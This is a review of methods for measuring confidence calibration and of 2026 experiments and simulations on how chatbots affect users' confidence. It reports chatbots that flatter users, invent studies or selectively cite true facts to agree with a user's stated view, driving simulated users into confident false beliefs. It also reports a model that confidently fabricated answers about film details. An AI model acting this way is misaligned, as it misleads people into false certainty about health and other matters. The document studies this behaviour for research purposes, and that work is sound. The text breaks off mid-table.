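The first part is larger when the reactions are strong, and the second subtracts points when one side outweighs the other. On scales from 0 to 6, someone who rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of the street closure at 5 scores 5. Someone who rates both at 1 scores 1, and someone who rates the benefits at 5 and the drawbacks at 1 scores −1.

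The wording of questions also matters. In the Florida survey, the effect of certainty depended on whether voters said their feelings and beliefs were mixed, but not on whether they said they felt "torn". A test that measured only whether people felt torn could miss the ambivalence that matters for stability.

Researchers should also measure certainty before the conversation. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020) found, in samples totaling 106,050 people, that certainty partly reflects a stable disposition, so some people are surer than others about most things. A high score after a chat may only reflect the user's disposition.

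Most of this research concerns evaluations, such as whether people like a store or support a policy, and may not fully apply to confidence in factual claims. But people can have mixed evidence about facts too. The man with flu might be 90% sure that antibiotics work because he has never heard otherwise, or because he has heard objections and decided the evidence for antibiotics was stronger. Asking him what he thinks counts against his belief would help distinguish these cases, and a follow-up in which a pharmacist corrects him would show whether his extra confidence makes him harder to persuade.

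## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, researchers ask people many questions with known answers and have them say how likely each of their answers is to be right.

Suppose a woman judges whether ten health claims are true or false. She gets six right and is 60% confident in every answer. She then discusses the claims with a chatbot and judges them again. She gives the same ten answers, but is now 90% confident in each.

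### The overconfidence gap

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap:

$$\text{gap} = \bar{f} - \bar{c}$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is mean confidence and $\bar{c}$ is the share of answers that are right. The woman's gap was 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 before the conversation and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, or 30 points, after it. A negative gap would mean she was underconfident.

Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in this average. Suppose a man is 100% confident in five answers, three of which are right, and 60% confident in five others, all of which are right. His mean confidence is 80% and his accuracy is also 80%, so the gap between the two is zero, although his confidence is 40 points too high on half the questions and 40 points too low on the other half.

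The gap can also mislead if researchers calculate it from the wrong kind of rating. Some studies have people choose an answer and rate their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. Others ask how likely a claim is to be true, from 0% to 100%, so a rating of 10% means 90% confidence that the claim is false. Suppose someone rates five claims at 90%, of which three are true, and five at 10%, of which two are true. The average rating is 50% and half the claims are true, which looks like perfect calibration. But this person judged each claim true or false with 90% confidence and was right about six of the ten, so the gap is 30 points.

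### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

A calibration curve shows errors that the gap can hide. Lichtenstein and colleagues explain that researchers draw one by sorting answers into groups by confidence, such as 60–69% and 70–79%, and plotting the share of right answers in each group against the group's mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident person's lie below it. The woman used only one confidence level each time, so each of her curves is a single point, on the diagonal before the conversation and 30 percentage points below it afterward.

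Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average distance from the diagonal, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} N_j\,\left|f_j - c_j\right|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $N_j$ is the number in group $j$, $f_j$ is the group's mean confidence and $c_j$ is its share of right answers. Adams and Adams scored people's confidence with the same kind of average in 1961, and machine-learning researchers now use it to check AI models. The woman's ECE rises from 0 to 30 points. The man whose errors canceled out has an ECE of 40 points, even though his gap is zero. But ECE doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers need the gap or the curve as well.

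### Scores that reward honest reporting

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Before the conversation, each of the woman's six right answers contributed (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of her four wrong ones (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Afterward, each right answer contributed 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33. She would have done better, scoring 0.25, by saying 50% every time, as if she had no idea whether any answer was right.

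The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best score they can expect by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose someone thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being right but reports $r$. The score this person should expect is:

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The reported number affects only the last term, which is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise. If the woman believes she has a 60% chance of being right, her expected score is 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.33 if she says 90%.

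Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper, meaning they don't always favor honest reports. If the score were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring, someone who is 60% confident could expect a penalty of 0.48 by saying 60% but only 0.40 by saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't proper either. Someone who usually gets 70% of answers right can get a low ECE by reporting 70% every time, even if she knows which answers she guessed.

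Using a proper scoring rule matters most when researchers pay people for accurate ratings. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, had students predict their quiz scores and paid them up to $2 for each set of predictions under a rule based on squared errors. They told the students that honest predictions would earn the most. Without such a payment, the scoring rule gives people no reason to report their confidence honestly, though they may still do so.

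The logarithmic score is also proper. For each question, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the person gave to the correct answer:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln q_i$$

For a right answer, $q_i$ is the stated confidence, and for a wrong one it is 1 minus that confidence. The woman's score worsens from 0.67 to 0.98. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If someone's confidence in a false claim rises from 90% to 99%, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence is infinite, so researchers who use this score have to stop people from choosing 100% or treat it as something slightly lower.

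### Splitting the Brier score

Two people can have the same Brier score for different reasons, for example because one knows less and the other is more overconfident. Murphy (1973) showed how to split the score into three parts:

$$B = \underbrace{\bar{c}(1-\bar{c})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(f_j-c_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(c_j-\bar{c})^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

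Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers and is highest, at 0.25, when half are right. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a higher value is better because it means the ratings carry information about accuracy. The split into these three terms is exact only if all answers in a group have the same confidence, so grouping answers at 60% with answers at 69% makes it approximate.

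The woman's uncertainty is 0.24 both times because she gets six answers right each time. Her resolution stays at zero because each time she gives every answer the same confidence. Only reliability changes, from 0 to 0.09, which accounts for the whole increase in her Brier score.

A person can have good resolution but bad calibration. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who gets 60% of answers right and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. The formula gives a resolution of 0.24, the highest possible at that accuracy, but also a reliability term of 0.262. This person can tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and would be much better calibrated if they learned to report close to zero confidence whenever they would now report 80%.

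### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Researchers often measure discrimination with a type 2 ROC curve. "Type 1" performance is how well people answer the questions, and "type 2" performance is how well they judge their own answers.

To draw the curve, researchers choose a cut-off, such as 80% confidence. They work out what share of right answers reach it (the hit rate) and what share of wrong answers do (the false alarm rate), then repeat this for other cut-offs and plot the hit rates against the false alarm rates. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and an area of 1 means every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

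The woman's area is 0.5 before and after, since all her ratings are tied. Suppose instead that the conversation had raised her confidence to 90% only for her six right answers and left the others at 60%:

| Measure | Before | After, 90% on all ten | After, 90% on right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | – | 0 | 0 |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 90% | 78% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 30 points | 18 points |
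| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Area under type 2 ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the last column, she is more overconfident on average than before the conversation, but much better at knowing which answers to rely on. The gap alone would make this conversation look harmful, and ECE alone couldn't distinguish it from the one that made her equally sure of everything.

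The area doesn't change if someone uses higher numbers but keeps the ratings in the same order, for example by saying 80%, 95% and 99% instead of 50%, 70% and 90%. The ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy can change, because it also depends on the distances between the ratings. But the area depends on how well people answer the questions. Someone who guesses every answer can't tell which ones are right, because they are right only by chance. A chatbot that teaches people some of the answers could therefore increase the area without making them better at judging what they know.

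Meta-d′ corrects for this. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two things apart, in this case true claims and false ones:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of true claims the person calls true, the false alarm rate is the share of false claims the person calls true, and $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Someone who answers "true" to 69% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones has a d′ of about 1. Meta-d′ is the d′ that someone who judged their own answers ideally would need to produce this person's confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 0.7, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is also about 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the available evidence when people judge their own answers.

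Some researchers consider meta-d′ the best available measure of how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their incorrect ones. But it assumes that the questions are about equally hard, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ becomes erratic when d′, which measures performance on the questions themselves, is close to zero. Meta-d′ suits laboratory tasks with hundreds of similar judgments better than a dozen varied health claims.

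### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

People can be overconfident in different ways, and Moore and Healy distinguish three:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as expecting nine right answers when you have six.
- Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't, or by more than you did.
- Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth, such as giving a range for the length of the Nile that is too narrow.

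Ratings of single answers can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time both overestimates their performance and is too sure of what they know. Researchers can separate the two by asking how many questions the person got right on the whole quiz and how certain they are of that number. They might correctly estimate that they got six right but be too certain that they didn't get five or seven.

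Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, the students said how likely they and a randomly chosen earlier participant were to get each possible score. On hard quizzes, where they averaged 0.71 right answers, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On easy quizzes, where they averaged 8.86, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 but placed themselves 0.48 points too high. At every level of difficulty, students showed overprecision, meaning they were too sure that their estimates were accurate. The ranges they gave about 90% probability contained the actual score only 73% of the time.

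The explanation for the reversal is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fall back on what they expected. A student's best estimate of her score lies between her expectation before the quiz, $m$, and her impression after it, $y$:

$$\text{estimate} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)y$$

The weight $\alpha$ is larger when the impression is less trustworthy. Suppose she expected to score 5, but the quiz was very hard and she correctly senses that she scored 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, she estimates her own score as 2. She is less sure how others did, so if $\alpha$ is 0.5 for them, she estimates their score as 3. She has overestimated her score but still thinks she did worse than average. This can happen even if she reasons perfectly, though it doesn't explain overprecision.

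A conversation with a chatbot could affect one kind of overconfidence and not the others, so researchers need to say which one they measured. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who took a reasoning test with AI help estimated their scores about 4 points too high. This is overestimation, and it doesn't show whether they thought they had done better than other people.

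### Why hard questions make people look overconfident

People generally look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. In 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Participants adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions, but not by enough.

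Statistical effects alone can produce this pattern, even though it looks like a psychological bias. In an example from Juslin, Winman and Olsson's *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), four people are each 75% confident and know enough to get 75% of such questions right. By luck, two of them score 80% and two score 70%. The high scorers now appear 5 points underconfident and the low scorers 5 points overconfident, although all four are perfectly calibrated.

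Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed how general the problem is. The covariance of two measures is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Across a series of tests, the covariance between accuracy and the gap is:

$$\text{cov}(\bar{c},\ \bar{f}-\bar{c}) = \text{cov}(\bar{c},\bar{f}) - \text{var}(\bar{c})$$

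A hard-easy effect appears whenever mean confidence rises by less than one point for each extra point of accuracy. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random will show the effect. So will someone whose confidence in every question is exactly right, because luck makes accuracy vary from test to test. Merkle calculated that, in one typical setup, the random error in people's ratings would need a variance of at least 0.167 to remove the effect. Estimates from experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03.

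The limits of the rating scale add to the problem. When ratings run from 50% to 100%, someone who gets everything right can't be overconfident, and someone who gets half right can't be underconfident. Random error can also only lower a rating that would otherwise be 100%. When Juslin and colleagues corrected for these limits and for chance variation in accuracy, the hard-easy effect in earlier studies almost disappeared.

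They also argued that studies of general knowledge exaggerate overconfidence because researchers tend to choose tricky questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about such questions, giving the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If a chatbot study asked only about popular misconceptions, most people would look overconfident before the conversation began. And if the chatbot helped people get more answers right, the gap between their confidence and accuracy might shrink only because the questions had become easier for them.

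### Regression to the mean

Random variation can make confidence appear to change between two measurements. Suppose people's confidence in a claim varies from day to day between 50% and 70%, averaging 60%. If researchers recruit only those who say 50% today, their ratings will average about 60% next time, even if a chatbot conversation in between has no effect. The conversation would seem to have raised confidence by 10 points. Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning some recruits to a conversation about something else, since their ratings should rise by the same amount.

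Random error in people's confidence ratings can make the same set of judgments look both overconfident and underconfident, depending on how researchers group them. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, noted that people tend to look overconfident when researchers group answers by stated confidence and check how many are right, but underconfident when researchers group events by their actual probability and average people's ratings.

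### Too few answers

With small samples, ECE is usually too high, because chance moves each group away from the diagonal and ECE counts every deviation as error. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 70% confidence will still have an ECE of about 11 points on average. With 100 such answers, the average is about 4 points. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the bias grows with more groups or fewer answers, and it can differ between the models researchers want to compare.

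Measured ECE could fall between the start and end of a conversation even if calibration hadn't improved. This could happen if people used the whole confidence scale beforehand and only 90% and 100% afterward, because there would then be fewer groups with more answers in each.

One correction estimates how much error chance alone would produce and subtracts it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that without such a correction, statistical tests reject well-calibrated models too often. Researchers can also choose the groups so that each has the same number of answers, which gave less biased results than equally wide groups in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). These methods come from work on AI models, which can answer thousands of questions. A person would get tired before answering that many, and the corrections can't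 replace the missing answers.

Luck can hide miscalibration as well. Lichtenstein and Phillips simulated someone who said 20% when the right figure was 35% and 80% when it was 70%. On a 100-question test, this person could appear perfectly calibrated up to half the time. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* repeats a recommendation to collect 200 answers per confidence level for a reliable calibration curve, which in practice means combining answers from many people. But if everyone answers the same few questions, one misleading question can distort the curve. Averaging across people can also hide overconfidence in some of them if others are underconfident.

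The overconfidence gap needs less data, especially for measuring change. The woman's ten answers are a small sample of what she knows about health, but they are the same both times, so any luck in getting six right cancels out when researchers subtract one gap from the other. Her gap on those questions grew by exactly 30 points. Ten answers can even be enough to show that 90% confidence is too high. If she really had a 90% chance of being right on each question, independently of the others, she would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

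### Ratings that aren't probabilities

In many studies, participants rate their confidence on a scale such as 1 ("not at all confident") to 4 ("very confident"). Fleming and Lau point out that researchers can check whether answers rated at 70% are right 70% of the time, but can't compare a 4 with a share of right answers. Converting a 3 out of 4 to 75% would invent a probability that the person never gave.

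These ratings can still show discrimination if the questions have right answers, because the type 2 ROC curve depends only on the order of the ratings. They can also show that someone became more confident, though not that the person became overconfident. Comparing people is harder, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* notes that people can choose to favor the high or low end of the scale, so a high average doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in ability. Percentages don't completely solve this problem, because some people say "90%" when they mean "fairly sure".

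Ratings of attitude certainty also can't be checked against a correct answer, because a question like whether the city should close a street doesn't have one. Even if the woman who wants her street closed gave her certainty as a percentage, nobody could use it to calculate a Brier score or a type 2 ROC curve.

To score her calibration, researchers would have to ask about a checkable claim. They could ask how likely she thinks it is that accidents on the street would fall by at least a quarter in the year after the closure, then count the accidents if the city closes it. They would need many such answers to judge how well calibrated she is about street closures. But this answer would measure her confidence in that prediction, not in her view that the street should close, which she might also hold because she likes the quiet.

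## Mathematical models of confidence that grows without evidence

Two mathematical models published in February 2026 show how a chatbot could make people overconfident even if they reason perfectly. In the basic version of each, the user applies Bayes' rule correctly but is wrong about how the chatbot chooses what to tell her.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

In the model by Batista and Griffiths, a user tells a chatbot her guess about something. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and replies with an example from the real world. An agreeing chatbot draws its example from the world as it would be if the guess were true. The user doesn't know that an agreeing chatbot does this, so she treats either reply as independent evidence.

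Suppose closing a street to cars reduces accidents, but many users don't know this and each thinks it 50% likely. Studies find a drop in accidents 80% of the time if closures work and 20% of the time if they don't. A user who hears about one study becomes 80% sure that closures work if it found a drop, and 80% sure that they don't if it found none.

The unbiased chatbot picks a study at random. Of its users, 80% hear about a drop and become 80% sure of the truth, while the other 20% become 80% sure of the falsehood. Everyone is 80% confident and 80% of them are right, so they are perfectly calibrated.

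The agreeing chatbot first hears what each user thinks. Half say that closures work and half say that they don't. It cites a study that found a drop to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, which comes to half of all users. Everyone is again 80% confident, but only 50% are right. Further replies make this worse:

| | Unbiased, one reply | Agreeing, one reply | Unbiased, nine replies | Agreeing, nine replies |
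|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Users who are right | 80% | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 30 points | 0 points | 48 points |
| Mean belief that closures work | 68% | 50% | 97% | 50% |

In the last row, someone who is 80% sure that closures don't work counts as 20% sure that they do. A researcher who tracked only this average would conclude that the agreeing chatbot had no effect. Tracking only confidence wouldn't show which chatbot was informing people, because confidence rose by the same amount with both.

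Real conversations can also raise confidence and accuracy together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who talked to a default chatbot became more certain on tasks with right answers and made smaller errors. A more sycophantic version raised certainty by about as much, but its effect on errors was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis adjusted for differences between tasks and between participants.

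Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any number of hypotheses. Write $p(h)$ for the user's belief in a hypothesis before the reply, $d$ for the reply and $h^*$ for the guess she states. Her average belief after the reply is:

$$\sum_{d}\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)=p(h)$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule, and the sum after it is how often the agreeing chatbot gives reply $d$. That sum equals the denominator, so the two cancel. Each reply therefore occurs exactly as often as the user expected given her own uncertainty, so beliefs don't change on average, although each individual's belief still moves toward one hypothesis or another.

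The user's confidence grows only if she does not know where the examples come from. If she knew that the chatbot drew them from her own guess, she would see that they are not evidence about closures, and she would stay at 50%.

The unchanged average depends on the strange assumption that people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. The man who is 60% sure that antibiotics cure flu would have to say so 60% of the time and say the opposite the other 40%. If men like him always stated the view they leaned toward, and replies were as strong as in the street example, their average belief would rise from 60% to 74% after one reply. Average belief can therefore reveal the harm when people start out leaning the same way, but it is most misleading when they start out evenly divided.

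### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people learn that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and try to work out the rule by proposing other sequences. They mostly propose sequences that fit their first guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by 2". The actual rule is "increasing numbers", so these sequences keep fitting it and the guess seems right.

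In the new version, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences, so participants couldn't mislead themselves through their own choice of tests. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, stated their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that guess was to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, so they saw only two new sequences before their final rating.

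The researchers compared five versions of the chatbot. All but one of them appear here with their effects on confidence:

| Chatbot | Sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Confirming | Fit the rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Disconfirming | Fit the rule but not the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
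| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The fifth version enthusiastically praised participants' thinking, again without instructions on choosing sequences, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as people who used the default chatbot. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the choice of examples matters, although the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. In one comparison they had planned, the confirming and disconfirming chatbots did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule (p = .143). People who used the default chatbot found the rule less often than people who used the disconfirming one, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = .043).

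The default chatbot had a small effect on confidence. Its users' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24), and the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. These users ended up 62 points more confident than those who saw random sequences, but 57 of those points came from the second group losing confidence. They also ended up 26 points more confident than users of the disconfirming chatbot, whose loss of confidence accounts for about 21 of those points.

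Ratings can't go below zero, so people whose confidence fell by 57 points on average must have started at an average of 57% or higher. Everyone began with the same sequence, so users of the default chatbot probably started at about the same level and finished above 60%, although only 6% of them had found the rule. Their overconfidence gap would then have been at least 55 points, most of it probably present before the chatbot supplied any new sequences. The default chatbot added a little to this overconfidence, but its larger failing was that it didn't reduce it, whereas two random sequences would have.

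Drop-out left final ratings missing for 16.1% of people who saw random sequences but only 1.8% of those with the confirming chatbot. People who found the task frustrating may have left, and they may have been the least confident or the most. But drop-out can't explain the main contrast, because the average fall in confidence in the random group would still have been about 48 points even if nobody who left had lost any.

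The contrast also appeared among people who didn't find the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. However, the study defined success strictly, counting "even numbers increasing by 2" as wrong even though it describes every sequence that many users of the confirming chatbot saw.

Batista and Griffiths argue that the default chatbot behaves like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. They found the two statistically equivalent, but their definition of equivalence allowed differences of up to 11.9 percentage points in discovery and 11.3 points in confidence, each about twice the default chatbot's own figure. Similar outcomes also don't prove that the two chatbots chose sequences in the same way, since the default chatbot could suppress discovery by picking merely unimaginative sequences.

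The task suits the theory well because each sequence is a separate piece of evidence and there is one right answer. As Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, the task is also abstract and low-stakes. People who discuss politics or their health start with stronger beliefs, which could make them harder to influence, but chatbots may also be more reluctant to contradict them.

### Delusional spirals in ideal reasoners

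Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) developed the second model, which covers longer conversations, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain documented cases in which people became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to chatbots at length.

The simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are. In each round, she states a view with probability proportional to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of news, each with a 60% chance of favoring the truth, and tells her about one. For example, one might be a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot.

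An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the view the user just stated, true or not. If she has said that vaccines worry her, it mentions the allergic reaction or cites an invented study that did find a link. The sycophancy rate is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. The user assumes that every reply is impartial.

The simulated user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure once she has seen twelve more replies against vaccines than for them. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reached 99% at any point.

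With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became more common as the sycophancy rate rose, and at 100% they happened in half of all conversations. At that rate the replies contain no information about vaccines, so the user tends to end up with whichever view they lean toward early on. Chatbots that made things up at random, regardless of what the user thought, also caused spirals, but fewer than sycophantic ones at every rate above zero. Sycophancy causes more spirals because each reply makes the user more likely to state the view that the next reply will support.

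Even a sycophancy rate of 10% raised the risk of a spiral significantly, but the simulation counts users who would tend to recover if the conversation went on long enough. At that rate, a user who was nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous would still hear evidence in favor of vaccines in about 54% of replies, so her confidence would tend to fall eventually. The simulation counts her because she might cancel a vaccination while her confidence was at its peak. Once the rate passes about 17%, most replies to such a user support the falsehood, and she tends to remain nearly certain.

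It's hard to say which sycophancy rate is realistic. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50–70% as a rough estimate for leading chatbots, based on research by Fanous and colleagues (2025). Batista and Griffiths cite a figure of 14.7% from the same research, which is the share of cases in which chatbots switched from a right answer to a wrong one after users disagreed. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks its evidence solely to support the user.

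Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made spirals less common but didn't eliminate them. A chatbot restricted to true statements can still choose which of the two pieces of news to mention. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two will support her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. If the chatbot always mentions a supporting piece whenever there is one, the true facts it reports push her further from the truth on average once she is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood.

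This result depends on the evidence being weak and mixed. If 95% of the news favored the truth, a chatbot restricted to facts would rarely find anything to support the false view. The result also depends on the user hearing from nobody else. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, another 2026 model, sycophantic feedback entrenches a belief once it passes a threshold, but strong enough outside evidence can reverse it.

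### Users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how sycophantic replies work but not how common they are. She first treats every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot. If the chatbot's replies keep matching what she just said, she concludes that it is probably sycophantic and gives them less weight.

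Informing users made catastrophic spirals much rarer. In *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the marketing news site PPC Land reports that the chart of results for informed users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for uninformed users. At sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, informed users still faced a significantly higher risk than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk declined because constant agreement is easy to spot.

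When the informed user talked to a chatbot that could only make true statements, her risk of spiraling rose with the sycophancy rate and was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at rates of 20% and above. This chatbot caused more spirals in the informed user than one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that she finds a biased selection of true facts harder to detect than invented ones.

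Although this user is vulnerable, she understands the chatbot correctly, so Bayes' rule keeps her calibrated. If she talked to many chatbots with the range of sycophancy rates she expects, at most about 1% of the beliefs in which she reached 99% confidence would be false. Sycophancy makes some of her conversations riskier than others without making her overconfident overall. She mainly loses the chance to learn. With a highly sycophantic chatbot, her confidence stays near 50% because she has no reliable information about vaccines.

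Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the simulation with 50 rounds per conversation. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, 44.5% of uninformed users became 99% sure of the falsehood, but fewer than 0.2% of informed users did at any sycophancy rate. Konigsberg then had each user talk to a second person who knew nothing about the chatbot. If the user was uninformed and the chatbot always sycophantic, the second person's belief in the truth ended up 11.4 points lower on average than if the chatbot had been impartial. The gap was still 9.8 points if the user was informed.

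Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much distortion as uninformed users do, because their moderate views don't arouse suspicion. A simpler explanation is that informed users have no knowledge of the truth to pass on. Half of the uninformed users are nearly certain of the truth and half are nearly certain of the falsehood, while the informed users are all close to 50%. Both groups average about 50%, and so do their listeners. Listeners in the comparison group do better because their partners learned the truth from an impartial chatbot. As in the street example, the average doesn't distinguish people who are confidently wrong from people who know they are uncertain.

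Few real people can, like the informed user, work out exactly how likely a chatbot with any given sycophancy rate is to give each reply. A warning label tells people much less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who did trusted the chatbot slightly less, but the banner did not reliably reduce how strongly they felt they were in the right. The estimates leaned towards a reduction, so a small benefit remains possible.

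In the simulation, the user's distrust automatically reduces the effect of each reply on her beliefs, but the experiment suggests that people can distrust a chatbot and still find its support convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this could be because the banner didn't make people feel any less understood or validated.

### Preventing false confidence by preventing learning

In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) used the same simulation to look for ways to stop spirals. Their example is a user who suspects a neighbor is spying on her. With a sycophancy rate of 90% and no intervention, 53.6% of simulated users became more than 90% sure of such a suspicion within 50 rounds.

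One intervention kept pulling users' beliefs back toward 50% whenever a spiral seemed likely, and it eliminated spirals. But average belief ended at 50% because users hardly changed their minds. An assistant that hedged every answer could also eliminate spirals, even if it left the nurse doubting a correct dose.

Another intervention saved the user's beliefs while they were still moderate and restored them if she seemed to be looking only for validation. This reduced spirals to 9.0% and left average belief in the suspicion at 32%. A real assistant couldn't do this directly, because it can't reset what a person thinks.

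Beaumaster and Schrater propose that an intervention should pass only if average belief ends up outside the range from 45% to 55%. The intervention that froze everyone at 50% would fail this test, but so would the agreeing chatbot in the street example, because half of its users are almost certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, so their average is also near 50%. The paper lists the simulation without any intervention as passing, although its average of 54% is inside the range. Comparing each user's confidence with whether she is right would distinguish all of these cases.

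These simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, an analysis of real chat logs from 2026, offers some support for the loop the simulations describe. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fit the logs better than one in which the chatbot does not influence the user. But those logs came from people who had already developed delusions. Finding out how chatbots affect ordinary users' confidence requires experiments in which people answer questions before and after a conversation.

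## Experiments on questions with known answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether people who become more confident with an AI's help are also right more often. Experiments have produced very different results, largely because the AI was usually right in some and almost always wrong in others.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. They could leave any question blank or write "I don't know", and the researchers counted either as suspending judgment. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions so that the model would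 make up answers, and it answered almost all the questions incorrectly.

In Study 1a, people without AI suspended judgment on 36% of questions and people with AI on 6%. About a tenth of requests to the model had failed, so Study 1b used recorded answers instead. Suspension was then 44% without AI and 3% with it. Studies 2 to 4 used the same recordings and also counted right answers. These are the results for people who received no payment for accuracy:

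| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
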